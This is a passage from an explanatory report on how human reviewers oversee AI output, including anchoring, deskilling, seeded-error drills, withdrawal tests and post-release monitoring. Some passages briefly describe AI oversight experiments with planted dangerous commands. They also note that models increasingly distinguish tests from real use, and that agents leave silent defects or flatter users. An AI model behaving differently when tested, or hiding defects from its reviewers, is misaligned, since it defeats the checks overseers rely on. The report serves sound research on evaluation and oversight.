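0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 0.68

The engineer would have done better alone. By the same formula, the AI would have to find about 84% of hazards for starting from its draft to be as good as working alone. Siddique gives this threshold as 74%, but the formula gives a total of only 76% when the AI finds 74%.

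Siddique calls the values illustrative and says nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The multiplication is also an assumption. An engineer who spends 30% as much effort on new searching might still find well over 30% as many hazards, because engineers often find the most in the first hours of a search.

Siddique compares four working arrangements, using the same 85% for an engineer and 65% for the AI:

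| Arrangement | Who does what | Hazards found, by Siddique's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency | The AI writes a draft and a person reviews it | 68% |
| Independent analysis | People and the AI work separately, and a lead analyst combines their lists | 88% |
| Tool augmentation | People do all the safety reasoning, and the AI handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| Human-initiated exploration | A person completes an analysis, then asks the AI what is missing | 90% |

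The first two aren't directly comparable, because the 88% assumes three people and the 68% only one. Siddique's formulas give 84% and 68% with one person in each, and 88% and 73% with three. Independent work stays about 15 points ahead either way.

However, 84% is slightly below the 85% that the engineer finds alone, which can't be right, because adding the AI's list can't remove hazards from the engineer's. This happens because the formula subtracts 12 points for blind spots that the person and the AI share, while the engineer's solo figure has no such deduction.

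The 90% figure for human-initiated exploration also depends on managers giving the engineer enough time. If a shorter schedule made the engineer find 15% fewer hazards in the first analysis, the total would fall to about 81%, below what the engineer could have found alone with the full schedule. As with the hospital's quota, managers could lose the benefit of the AI by using it to justify a shorter schedule. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for predicting how many hazards a team will find.

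### Reading the AI's list first

A human reviewer may catch fewer of the errors an AI missed after seeing the AI's findings. Suppose an AI reviewer finds 70% of the errors in a set of X-ray reports, and a radiologist working alone finds 60%. If they work separately and all errors are equally hard to find, the radiologist finds 60% of the errors that the AI missed. If the radiologist reads the AI's list first, that share might drop to 20%.

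| Per 1,000 errors | AI finds | Radiologist adds | Total found | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They work separately | 700 | 180 | 880 (88%) | 120 |
| The radiologist sees the AI's list first | 700 | 60 | 760 (76%) | 240 |

Twice as many errors go undetected when the radiologist sees the list first. The hospital might not notice, because 76% is still better than either the AI or the radiologist achieves alone. It would have to try both arrangements to find the difference.

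The 88% is probably too high, because two reviewers who work separately can still miss the same things. A faint fracture, for example, is hard for both to see. If the radiologist found only 40% of the errors that the AI missed, the two together would find 82%.

Anthropic's planted commands illustrate the problem. Although the testers didn't see the automated check's decisions, they refused only 6 of the 116 commands it had allowed (5%), compared with 13.6% of all the commands. Adding the testers' refusals to the automated check's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

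*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models mathematically how an AI's help affects a person's accuracy. In the model, the effect depends on how much the AI's evidence duplicates the person's and how the person combines the two. A more capable AI can make the team less accurate.

The example also assumes that the radiologist accepts everything the AI correctly finds. If the radiologist saw the AI's list first and wrongly dismissed 10% of its correct findings, the pair would lose 70 of the errors the AI had found, and the radiologist would add only 60. Together they would find 69% of the errors, slightly fewer than the AI alone.

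An experiment on code review resembles the example, although it used GPT-4, which is now an old model. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) inserted faults into short programs and asked each of 29 developers to review three of the programs under different conditions. In one condition, the developers started with a review by GPT-4, which on average mentioned 42% of the inserted faults. Their final reviews covered a median of 50%, the same as when they worked without AI.

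If the developers had found half of the faults the AI missed, the total found would have been about 71%. They seem to have found closer to 14% of those missed faults. Both figures are rough because they combine an average with a median. But the developers also commented mostly on the lines the AI had pointed out, which supports the idea that its review narrowed their search. The review didn't save them time. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the person has finished their own.

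### Whether AI help improves human judgement

On average, AI help makes people more accurate, but a person working with AI often does worse than the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52).

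Margondai and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which the pair fell 0.23 standard deviations short. Those experiments mostly used older, simpler systems, but the newer estimate doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of diagnostic reasoning with 50 physicians. Those with a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group, so the physicians who had it apparently used little of what it could offer.

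The opposite mistake is to follow the AI when it is wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them incorrect suggestions. They also cite an experiment in which recruiters given a better AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately flawed one.

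#### Showing evidence instead of verdicts

The type of help seems to matter. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), paid online participants checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual participants judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of participants. Using the majority vote for these sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

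The researchers then gave participants different kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better than unaided participants when the AI was right, but worse when it was wrong. Those who saw only the search results and quotations the AI had collected did better when the AI was right (79.3%, against 71.3% unaided) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5%).

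With this evidence, the combined system's accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because the participants with the evidence did their checking later and many had done the task before. In a further round, unaided participants' accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing participants the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

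The participants' improvement is compatible with the claim that oversight degrades the overseer. They were learning a new task in sessions of a few hours, and the AI was often wrong about the sentences they checked with its help, whereas Mitchell and colleagues are concerned with people who supervise a mostly reliable system for much longer. The more important result for an organisation is that the help worked at first but later became useless or harmful, so one test at the start isn't enough.

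Court staff also seem to benefit from help they can check. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court may rule for the other side, but someone must first confirm that the claim meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers whose AI assistant cited its sources were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took over 25% less time. The citations probably helped because reviewers could check the AI's statements against the documents. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

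#### Supervising agents and harder tasks

An agent's work is harder to check than a single sentence, because an error may be hidden in a long series of steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested ways of presenting a web-browsing agent's work. They designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

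Only 12 people took part in each of the three studies, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. A tidy summary could make this problem worse, because it shows that the plan was sensible but not whether the agent carried it out correctly.

People may also have little to add when the AI is much better than they are. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 online participants on questions about science, long texts, factual claims and deception. The AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the participants' majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have gained only about 9 percentage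 points over the AI alone. The best method the researchers tried gained 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

Showing people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions it was least certain about raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. The gain came mainly from questions the AI had answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 points. They improved by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, which wasn't statistically significant. The help mostly led people to adopt the AI's correct answers, but a supervisor needs to notice the wrong ones.

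Experts might have added more than these participants did, especially on the science questions. But models have improved since GPT-5-mini, so they probably make fewer errors that an untrained person could catch.

Organisations still have reasons not to leave oversight to AI. Xu and colleagues point out that an AI supervisor may share blind spots with the system it supervises. In their study, people did slightly better than the AI on one of the three sets of questions about deception, and people and the AI tended to notice different signs of it. But the AI's confidence on the deception questions predicted its errors no better than chance. Asking people to check only what the AI is unsure of worked for Jain and colleagues' factual sentences, but it would fail for deception, which may be what a supervisor most needs to catch.

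## Designing an evaluation before release

In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, AI help worked at first but later stopped working. To find such changes before release, a maker has to test people more than once, but few AI evaluations test people at all.

### What common evaluations measure

Many evaluations score a model's answers. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested whether 26 models give replies that encourage intimacy, dependence or prolonged use. It used 969 opening messages, some typed by real ChatGPT users and the rest rewritten from real ones. An AI judge checked each reply against rules such as not flattering the user. Grok-4.7 broke the rules in 13.8% of checks, the lowest rate, compared with 67.3% for Grok-3. Fewer people may become dependent on the newer model, but the evaluation didn't measure this because no users read the replies.

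Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, took more account of the user. An AI judge that knew nothing about the user rated three models' health and financial advice as safe, at 5 out of 7. When the judge also read the profile of a highly vulnerable user, its rating fell to 3. But the profile is fixed, so this method can't show whether someone who gets advice every week stops questioning it.

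Other evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack, and their results don't depend on users' habits. Bengio and colleagues warn that testing before release has also become less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use.

Studies of misuse uplift test people to measure how much a model increases their ability to cause harm, compared with existing tools such as a search engine. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want developers to run such studies routinely. But these studies don't measure what people can still do after months of using the model.

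The X-ray AI would get the same results on all of these tests in January and December, even if the radiologist's catch rate had fallen in between.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three layers. For the X-ray AI, the capability layer covers how often the AI misses a finding. The human interaction layer covers how many of those misses radiologists catch and how well they read X-rays without the AI. The systemic impact layer covers wider effects, such as whether a region still trains enough radiologists who can work unaided. Weidinger and colleagues reviewed the evaluations they could find up to October 2023 and found few in the second and third layers.

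An hour-long test of people using the AI isn't enough, because some effects appear only over time, as Weidinger and colleagues note. In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (2024), Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues use the term "interaction harms" for harms that build up through repeated use, including overreliance. They argue that most evaluations miss these harms because they test single replies, treat all users as alike and measure the model's output instead of its effect on people. Researchers lack the tools to study repeated use, since most platforms for studies with human participants support only single sessions.

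### What developers and governments test now

Developers have run some studies with people, mostly on misuse. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published uplift results, most of them from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. No sample size is given for four of them, and one is based on 24 participants, eight in each condition.

Two studies come closer to the kind of evaluation needed in the X-ray example. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands measured how often people catch a dangerous action, though only within one session. Ibrahim and colleagues describe research that combined millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of the same users' emotional well-being. That research followed people over time but didn't test their skills.

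NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which began in 2024, has three levels of testing. Testers examine the model, try to make it misbehave, and observe people using it in more ordinary conditions. The last level could show how people respond to errors, but testers could detect a change in those responses only if the same people came back.

Third parties do most of the testing after release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) counts 248 sources that evaluated models' social impacts after release, 211 of them entirely from third parties. Third parties can rarely follow a product's users for months, because the developer holds the usage data.

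### Five design choices

A maker first has to choose what to test. Testing the model alone is cheap and easy to repeat, and is enough if nobody will check the output. If the maker counts on users to catch errors, it has to test users and the model together. If managers decide how fast those users work, the test should include managers too.

The second choice is the comparison group. A before-and-after comparison can't isolate the AI's effect, so evaluators should randomly assign some people to work without it. A developer deciding whether to replace one version with another needs a group that keeps the old version.

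Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, uses an invented example to show how much the choice of comparison matters. People who practised checking claims with AI later judge 70% of new claims correctly on their own. People who practised without AI also score 70%, and people who didn't practise score 60%. Practising with AI therefore helped people, but no more than practising without it would have. For radiologists, practice without AI is the right comparison, because they would still be reading images if they didn't have the AI.

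The third choice is how long people use the system before the test. Short studies are cheaper and lose fewer participants, and Liu and colleagues found effects within 15 minutes. But habits may take months to form. One solution is to repeat the test until two successive results differ by less than a margin chosen in advance. Each test gives people practice, so some participants should take only the last one.

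The evaluation should measure the outcome the maker cares about, such as errors caught, rather than a substitute such as confidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained silent defects. Participants often missed these defects but felt highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. The interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested also raised confidence more than accuracy, so it would have done well in a satisfaction survey.

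Finally, the maker should set the acceptance criterion before it sees any results. Otherwise it can always find a reason to tolerate a drop in the catch rate. The criterion can be based on how much harm a hospital will accept. If the AI misses 20 findings per 1,000 scans and the hospital will accept at most 6 of those misses in final reports, radiologists have to catch at least 70% of them.

### The withdrawal test

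A withdrawal test measures people's unaided performance before they use a system and again after it is taken away. It has four steps:

1. Everyone does a set of cases without the system.
2. Chance decides who works with the system for the next few months and who works without it.
3. The researchers remove the system and give everyone new cases to do unaided.
4. They repeat the unaided test with different cases after a delay.

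The result is the difference between the two groups' unaided scores. Trattner calls this the epistemic transfer effect and distinguishes it from "tool-removal cost", the difference between performance with and without the tool at a single time. Tool-removal cost is easy to mistake for deskilling. Suppose radiologists find 90% of fractures with the AI and 75% without it. The tool-removal cost is 15 percentage points, but if they also found 75% before they used the AI, they have lost no skill.

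Trattner suggests delaying the test by 7 to 14 days to capture what people retain. A hospital should also test radiologists on their first day without the system, because outages begin without warning and two weeks of unaided work may restore their old habits before the delayed test.

A test of how people perform after losing access to an AI system has to use new cases. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, a randomised experiment from 2026, found no evidence that people did worse after losing access to an AI assistant, and less-educated participants did slightly better. This is evidence against assuming that AI always harms later performance. But the follow-up questions concerned the task participants had just completed, so they could draw on what the AI had helped them work out. A radiologist who remembers the AI's diagnosis of an image would likewise do well on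 the same image.

Removing a tool can also disrupt people simply because their screen changes. Liu and colleagues controlled for this in their second experiment by giving the control group a sidebar of worked solutions and then removing that too. A hospital could give its comparison group a panel that shows the patient's history, and remove it on the same day that the other group loses the AI.

Dropouts are a further risk because radiologists who struggle without the AI may skip the last test. In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so the groups were no longer comparable. Trattner recommends estimating the effect for everyone originally assigned and reporting how the conclusion changes under different assumptions about the missing scores. If a fifth of participants are likely to leave, the researchers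 need to recruit 25% more people than they want to test.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that people kept their skill, since a small study can miss a large loss. To conclude that the loss is negligible, researchers have to choose a margin in advance and show that the whole confidence interval lies within it.

### The seeded-error test

In a seeded-error test, researchers place known errors in a system's output and measure what share of them people catch. Researchers can't get this figure from ordinary work, because nobody knows about the errors that everyone missed.

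Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose such tests for workplaces, on the model of the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. An organisation would:

1. decide what kind of mistake to introduce
2. assess the risk
3. run the drill
4. check for unintended harm
5. help people who relied too much on the AI

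Their medical example is an AI that drafts doctors' emails to patients. In about one email in a thousand, the AI would insert a small but important medical error as a drill. The email system would block the message if the doctor tried to send it, and doctors could suspend the drills when a patient needed an urgent reply.

Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. A missed error therefore counts only if the person could have caught it. Suppose radiologists find 85% of a set of fractures without an AI draft, but only 60% when the draft leaves them out. They miss 40% with the draft and would have missed 15% anyway, so the draft accounts for the other 25 percentage points.

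Drills are better at measuring a group than at judging individuals. In an example from Hunter and colleagues, a medical student would pass by reporting every error and be flagged for missing one. With five seeded errors, a student who normally catches 80% of errors would pass only about a third of the time.

They also warn that drills can make staff anxious or too sceptical, or drive them to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. Feedback after each drill could make people more careful, which is useful in training but distorts a measurement. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with about 150 medical students to test whether drills reduce overreliance, but report no results.

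#### Threat image projection

Airports already run seeded-error tests on a large scale. Security officers seldom see a real bomb or gun in luggage, so many airports use threat image projection. The software inserts an old X-ray image of a weapon into the scan of a passenger's bag, records whether the officer spots it and gives feedback. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they can resume screening.

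Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied one European airport where officers caught 88% of the projected threats. They asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images, deliberately including extra images that had been missed. After correcting for this, they found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags.

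If officers can recognise the fakes, the hit rate overstates how many real weapons they would find. Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the method useful because officers judged two thirds of the images realistic. A hospital could avoid much of the problem by using findings that the AI missed in the past. These are probably more realistic than mistakes from a model instructed to mislead the user, one of the methods Hunter and colleagues suggest.

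### The free-choice test

The other two tests usually fix the workload, which hides risk compensation. In a free-choice test, people are randomly assigned systems that differ in safety, and they decide how fast to work and how much to hand over to the system.

In the Munich taxi experiment, drivers with and without anti-lock brakes could drive as they liked. The nearest equivalent for AI is the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, who randomised the price of the AI's help and let people choose when to ask for it. A test of risk compensation would instead vary the AI's error rate.

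For the X-ray AI, researchers could compare an older version with one that makes fewer errors. Some radiologists would keep a fixed pace and others would choose their own. The figures below are invented.

| | Scans per hour | Escaped errors per 1,000 scans | Escaped errors per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | 10 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Newer version, fixed pace | 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Newer version, chosen pace | 13 | 2.5 | 3.25 |

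When radiologists read at a fixed pace, the newer version halves the number of undetected errors. When they choose their own pace, they read more scans and check each one less carefully, and the reduction shrinks to 19%. In the earlier formula, *e* is about 0.7.

This test only works if participants gain something by reading scans faster, such as higher pay or an earlier finish. In many hospitals, managers also set the pace, so the researchers should show managers the AI's record and ask them to set the next month's quota. Managers may set a different quota if nobody has to work under it, so at least some departments should put theirs into effect.

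### How many cases

To compare two detection rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each group or phase needs about:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Power is the chance that a study detects a real difference of a given size. The formula gives about 820 cases per phase for a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, as reported in the Polish colonoscopy study.

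Showing that there was no important loss can take many more cases. If unaided detection really stayed at 28.4%, researchers would need about 2,800 cases per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of 3 percentage points or more.

These figures assume that every case is independent, but cases that one radiologist reads tend to have similar results. If each radiologist reads *m* cases and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the researchers have to multiply the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With a correlation of just 0.02, the 820 cases become:

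| Radiologists per group | Cases each | Total cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No number is enough | – |
| 20 | 224 | 4,480 |
| 40 | 35 | 1,400 |
| 80 | 13 | 1,040 |

More cases can't make up for too few radiologists. With ten, even a million cases would give no more information than 500 independent ones. This figure assumes a correlation of 0.02, which a pilot study should estimate. Trattner recommends simulating the whole study instead of using a simple formula, because cases differ in difficulty as well as people in skill.

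A seeded-error test can be smaller. Estimating a catch rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 seeded errors, but detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 at each measurement. At Hunter and colleagues' rate of one in a thousand, 96 errors would require 96,000 drafts. Seeding errors more often shortens the test, but people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common.

### A plan for the X-ray AI

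Suppose the maker recruits 80 radiologists from several hospitals for a nine-month trial before general release.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Month 0 | Each radiologist reads 100 old images unaided, 35 of which have a confirmed finding |
| Months 1 to 6 | Chance assigns 40 radiologists to work with the AI and 40 to work without it, all at the usual pace |
| Months 1 and 6 | The researchers add nine old images to each radiologist's normal work. Those with the AI see a draft that omits the finding, and the others see no draft |
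| Month 7 | The AI is unavailable for two weeks. Everyone reads 100 new images at the start and another 100 at the end |
| Months 8 and 9 | The AI returns. After a month, half of those who use it may set their own pace |

Because the images are old, no patient's care depends on a faulty draft. The 65 normal images in each unaided test keep findings from being unrealistically common and show whether radiologists have started to report things that aren't there.

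If each radiologist reads 1,400 scans a month and the AI misses a finding in 2% of them, seeding nine extra errors per radiologist raises the rate to about 2.6%, which should be too small a change to alert anyone. Across 40 radiologists, each round of seeding provides 360 errors, enough to detect a 10-percentage-point fall in the catch rate even after allowing for some correlation.

The free-choice stage comes last because a faster pace could affect the radiologists' skill and so distort the withdrawal test. Only 20 people choose their own pace in this stage, so it would detect a large response but might miss a modest one.

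The maker could register three criteria before the trial:

- **Catch rate:** in month 6, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is at least 70%.
- **Unaided reading:** in both tests in month 7, the 90% interval rules out the AI group finding 6 points fewer of the confirmed findings than the comparison group.
- **Total misses:** at the pace radiologists choose, they miss no more findings per 100 hours than the comparison group.

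If each group has 40 radiologists and radiologists normally find 80% of the confirmed findings, an AI that had no effect on skill would have about a 92% chance of meeting the second criterion on any one test. A hospital might reasonably relax the third criterion if the extra scans benefit patients, but it should decide this before the trial.

At ten images an hour, the unaided tests alone would take 2,400 hours of radiologists' time. The volunteers would also know that researchers are watching them, so their catch rate may be higher than in ordinary work. Failing a criterion is therefore more informative than passing one. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a similar weakness in oversight research generally, where controlled studies mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures.

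### Adapting the framework for misuse uplift

Developers who already run uplift studies could add most of these measurements. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing at least people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Their main measure is the performance of people with the AI divided by that of people alone. A ratio of 2 means the AI doubles their performance.

To detect a change in the user, researchers would need to repeat all three conditions after months of use. They would also have to keep the original baseline, as these invented figures show:

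| Findings detected | Month 1 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 70% | 60% |
| AI alone | 75% | 75% |
| Radiologist with AI | 84% | 78% |
| Ratio to radiologist alone in the same month | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| Ratio to radiologist alone in month 1 | 1.20 | 1.11 |

The AI seems to help more after a year if radiologists' performance with it is compared with their performance without it in the same month. That ratio has risen only because the radiologists have become worse without the AI. Almost half of the gain has gone when the baseline is their unassisted performance in month 1.

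Vaccaro and colleagues' advice on statistics carries over well. They consider it worse to miss a real danger than to raise a false alarm, so they ask for 95% power. Detecting the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with that power takes about 1,360 cases per phase rather than 820, before any allowance for clustering. They also want researchers to register their plans in advance.

The X-ray study is easier in one respect, because researchers can test radiologists on their actual job. In uplift studies, researchers can't ask volunteers to carry out a real biological attack, so they use harmless tasks, and performance on these may poorly predict performance on the dangerous one.

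### When models change faster than studies finish

A nine-month trial may end long after the model it tested is no longer available. A company that releases four models every seven weeks would release more than 20 during the trial.

A hospital can keep one version of its AI for a year, and probably should if the tool is safety-critical. Most users of chatbots and agents don't have this option, because the developer updates the product for them.

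Researchers can also study how people respond to a property of a system, such as its error rate, rather than to one model. For example, they could randomly assign radiologists to receive drafts with errors planted in 1%, 2% or 5% of cases, then measure what share of the errors each group catches after six months. The maker can measure a new version's error rate within days and use these results to estimate how many errors radiologists will miss. The estimate would fail if the new version made different kinds of error or presented its drafts differently, so either change should lead to a new test with planted errors. That test should include people who used the old version, because they bring their habits to the new one.

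Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from a model's benchmark scores and reserving human studies for spot checks and worrying forecasts. This could eventually save a lot of time, but the predictions would have to be based on many earlier human studies. The nine uplift results they list cover different tasks and often lack basic details, and there are even fewer data on long-term changes in users. Benchmarks also measure only the model, so two products with the same scores but different interfaces would get the same forecast.

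#### Simulated users

Evaluators can also save time by replacing human participants with language models that simulate users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

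*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. A developer therefore can't correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount. The simulated users also exposed different failures from those that real users met.

The problem is worse when measuring changes over time. A simulated radiologist does not lose skill through lack of practice. Researchers could instruct it to check less each month, but the result would only repeat their assumption. Simulated users can still help find faults in a test's software before people take part. Ibrahim and colleagues also see a role for them where a study could hurt participants, such as research on mental health risks.

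#### Short substitutes for long studies

A short test could replace a long one if researchers had shown that it predicts the long-term result. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that once experiments with people have linked a model behaviour to a harm, testers can check for the behaviour alone.

The X-ray trial could provide such a link. If the radiologists whose catch rates drop in the first month also have the lowest catch rates in month 6, later trials of similar products might stop after a month. But this would show only that early drops predict which radiologists will do badly. Researchers would need long trials of several products to learn whether early drops also predict which products will cause harm.

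They would also have to decide how accurate a prediction must be. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example, that results on a harmless task used in place of a dangerous one should explain more than 25% of the variation in the real outcome. A substitute that barely met this standard would leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained. That may be enough to decide which products need a full trial first, but not to exempt a product from one.

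## Monitoring after release and deciding when to act

The nine-month trial of the X-ray AI may end before the radiologists' habits have settled, and its volunteers know that researchers are watching them. The maker and the hospital therefore also need data from ordinary use. They can't rely on an accident to alert them, because radiologists adapt over months and no single event marks the change.

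### Why incident databases miss slow harms

The best-known public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on news, legal and regulatory reports, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children. Someone therefore has to notice a harm, connect it to an AI and make it public before it reaches these databases.

Some databases also define incidents in a way that leaves out gradual change. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions. The AIAAIC Repository requires a "sudden" event, and the AI Incident Database requires an event that did harm or nearly did. The OECD also accepts a "series of events", which could include a year of declining attention. But its database depends on news reports too (*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 2026), and news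 outlets wouldn't normally report that a radiologist has started skimming.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) considers harms that accumulate without a single trigger unlikely to appear in these databases. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) found that AI's politeness caused only 0.4% of the incidents it examined, but cautions that such failures take time to surface and may not be newsworthy.

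A hospital's own incident reports have a similar weakness. Suppose 20 radiologists each read 1,400 scans a month, and escaped errors rise from 4 to 6 per 1,000 scans, or 56 more a month. If only one in 20 of these errors is ever reported, the hospital receives about 8 reports a month instead of 6, which could easily be chance. Reports may also arrive long after the scan, and radiologists already missed some fractures before the AI was introduced.

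Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries also collect reports of near misses, and that AI has no widely used system for this. A near miss here is an AI error that a radiologist catches. If the AI misses 20 findings per 1,000 scans and the catch rate falls from 80% to 70%, near misses drop from 16 to 14 per 1,000 while uncaught errors rise from 4 to 6. The hospital could then wrongly conclude from the near-miss reports that safety had improved.

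### How carmakers and drug regulators do it

Clause 13 of ISO 21448 requires carmakers to plan, before release, how they will observe their cars in use. One purpose is to check whether the maker's estimate of the remaining risk was accurate, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). The same check would work well for the X-ray AI. Its maker might estimate at release that the AI will miss 20 findings per 1,000 scans and that radiologists will catch 80% of them, leaving 4 undetected. To check that estimate, the maker has to measure both the AI's miss rate and the share of misses that radiologists catch. If it measures only the miss rate, it won't notice if radiologists catch fewer than 80%.

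Carmakers mostly monitor for individual events. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how BMW watches customers' cars for deviations from expected safe behaviour. It reports that everything BMW tracks on its Level 3 system is within expected norms. Reichenbächer and colleagues list three kinds of event that an onboard recorder can capture: emergency reactions by the system, unexpected takeovers by the driver, and cases in which the car brings itself to a safe state. Such records can expose a road layout that nobody had tested. They are less suited to detecting that a driver pays slightly less attention each month. To detect that, a maker would have to sample attention at regular intervals, whether or not anything had happened.

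Drug safety monitoring started with harm in normal use. The older definition of an adverse reaction, reproduced in PPRI's *Adverse reaction*, covers a harmful and unintended response to a medicine at "doses normally used in man". Under this definition, harm counted even if the tablet had no defects and the patient took it exactly as prescribed.

In 2010 the EU widened its definition of an adverse reaction to include the effects of medication errors and of use outside the terms of a medicine's authorisation, including misuse and abuse. Guidance from Romania's medicines agency, ANM (2013), also lists overdose and exposure at work. AI taxonomies have developed in the opposite direction. They began with accidents and misuse, and their compilers are still working out how to classify harm that involves neither.

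When harm is reported before anyone judges how the product was used, the person reporting it doesn't have to prove that the use was correct. A nurse can report a rash without first deciding whether the patient took the tablets correctly. If hospitals reported harm from AI in the same way, they could record a missed fracture without first settling whether skimming the AI's output is misuse.

Drug reporting is also limited because it depends on someone suspecting the medicine. That is easy with an unusual rash but hard with a heart attack, which many patients would have had anyway. Reporting on the X-ray AI has the same limit. A missed fracture is more like the heart attack, so the hospital needs to measure rates as well as collect reports.

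### A monitoring plan for the X-ray AI

Suppose the hospital with 20 radiologists starts at 10 scans an hour and a catch rate of 80%, and accepts at most 6 escaped errors per 1,000 scans. The thresholds below are examples.

| Measure | Mechanism it tracks | Possible false alarm | Threshold and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent per report | Reduced checking | Radiologists have become quicker at using the software | 20% below the second month's level for similar scans: bring forward the next seeded-error test |
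| Share of drafts changed to add a finding | Reduced checking | An update has made the AI miss fewer findings | Below 1.4%: recheck the AI's miss rate and bring forward the seeded-error test |
| Catch rate on seeded errors | Reduced checking, or loss of the skill it requires | This quarter's errors are harder to see | Below 76%: repeat within a month. Below 70%: lower the quota and add a second reader |
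| Unaided reading score | Deskilling | Radiologists aren't trying hard on a test that doesn't affect patients | 6 points below the score from before the AI: schedule practice with feedback |
| Scans per hour | Risk compensation | More of the scans are simple ones | 10% above the pace at the last seeded-error test: no further increase until the next test |

The hospital's software can record the first two measures and the last at almost no cost, but they are indirect. For example, if the AI misses 20 findings per 1,000 scans and radiologists catch 70% of them, they add a finding to 14 drafts, which is the 1.4% threshold. They would add the same number if the AI missed only 17.5 and they still caught 80%. The hospital can tell these cases apart with seeded errors because it knows how many it planted.

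With 15 seeded errors per radiologist each quarter, all in old images, the hospital would have 300 in total. That is enough to estimate the catch rate to within about 6 percentage points, so the first warning comes at 76% rather than 70%.

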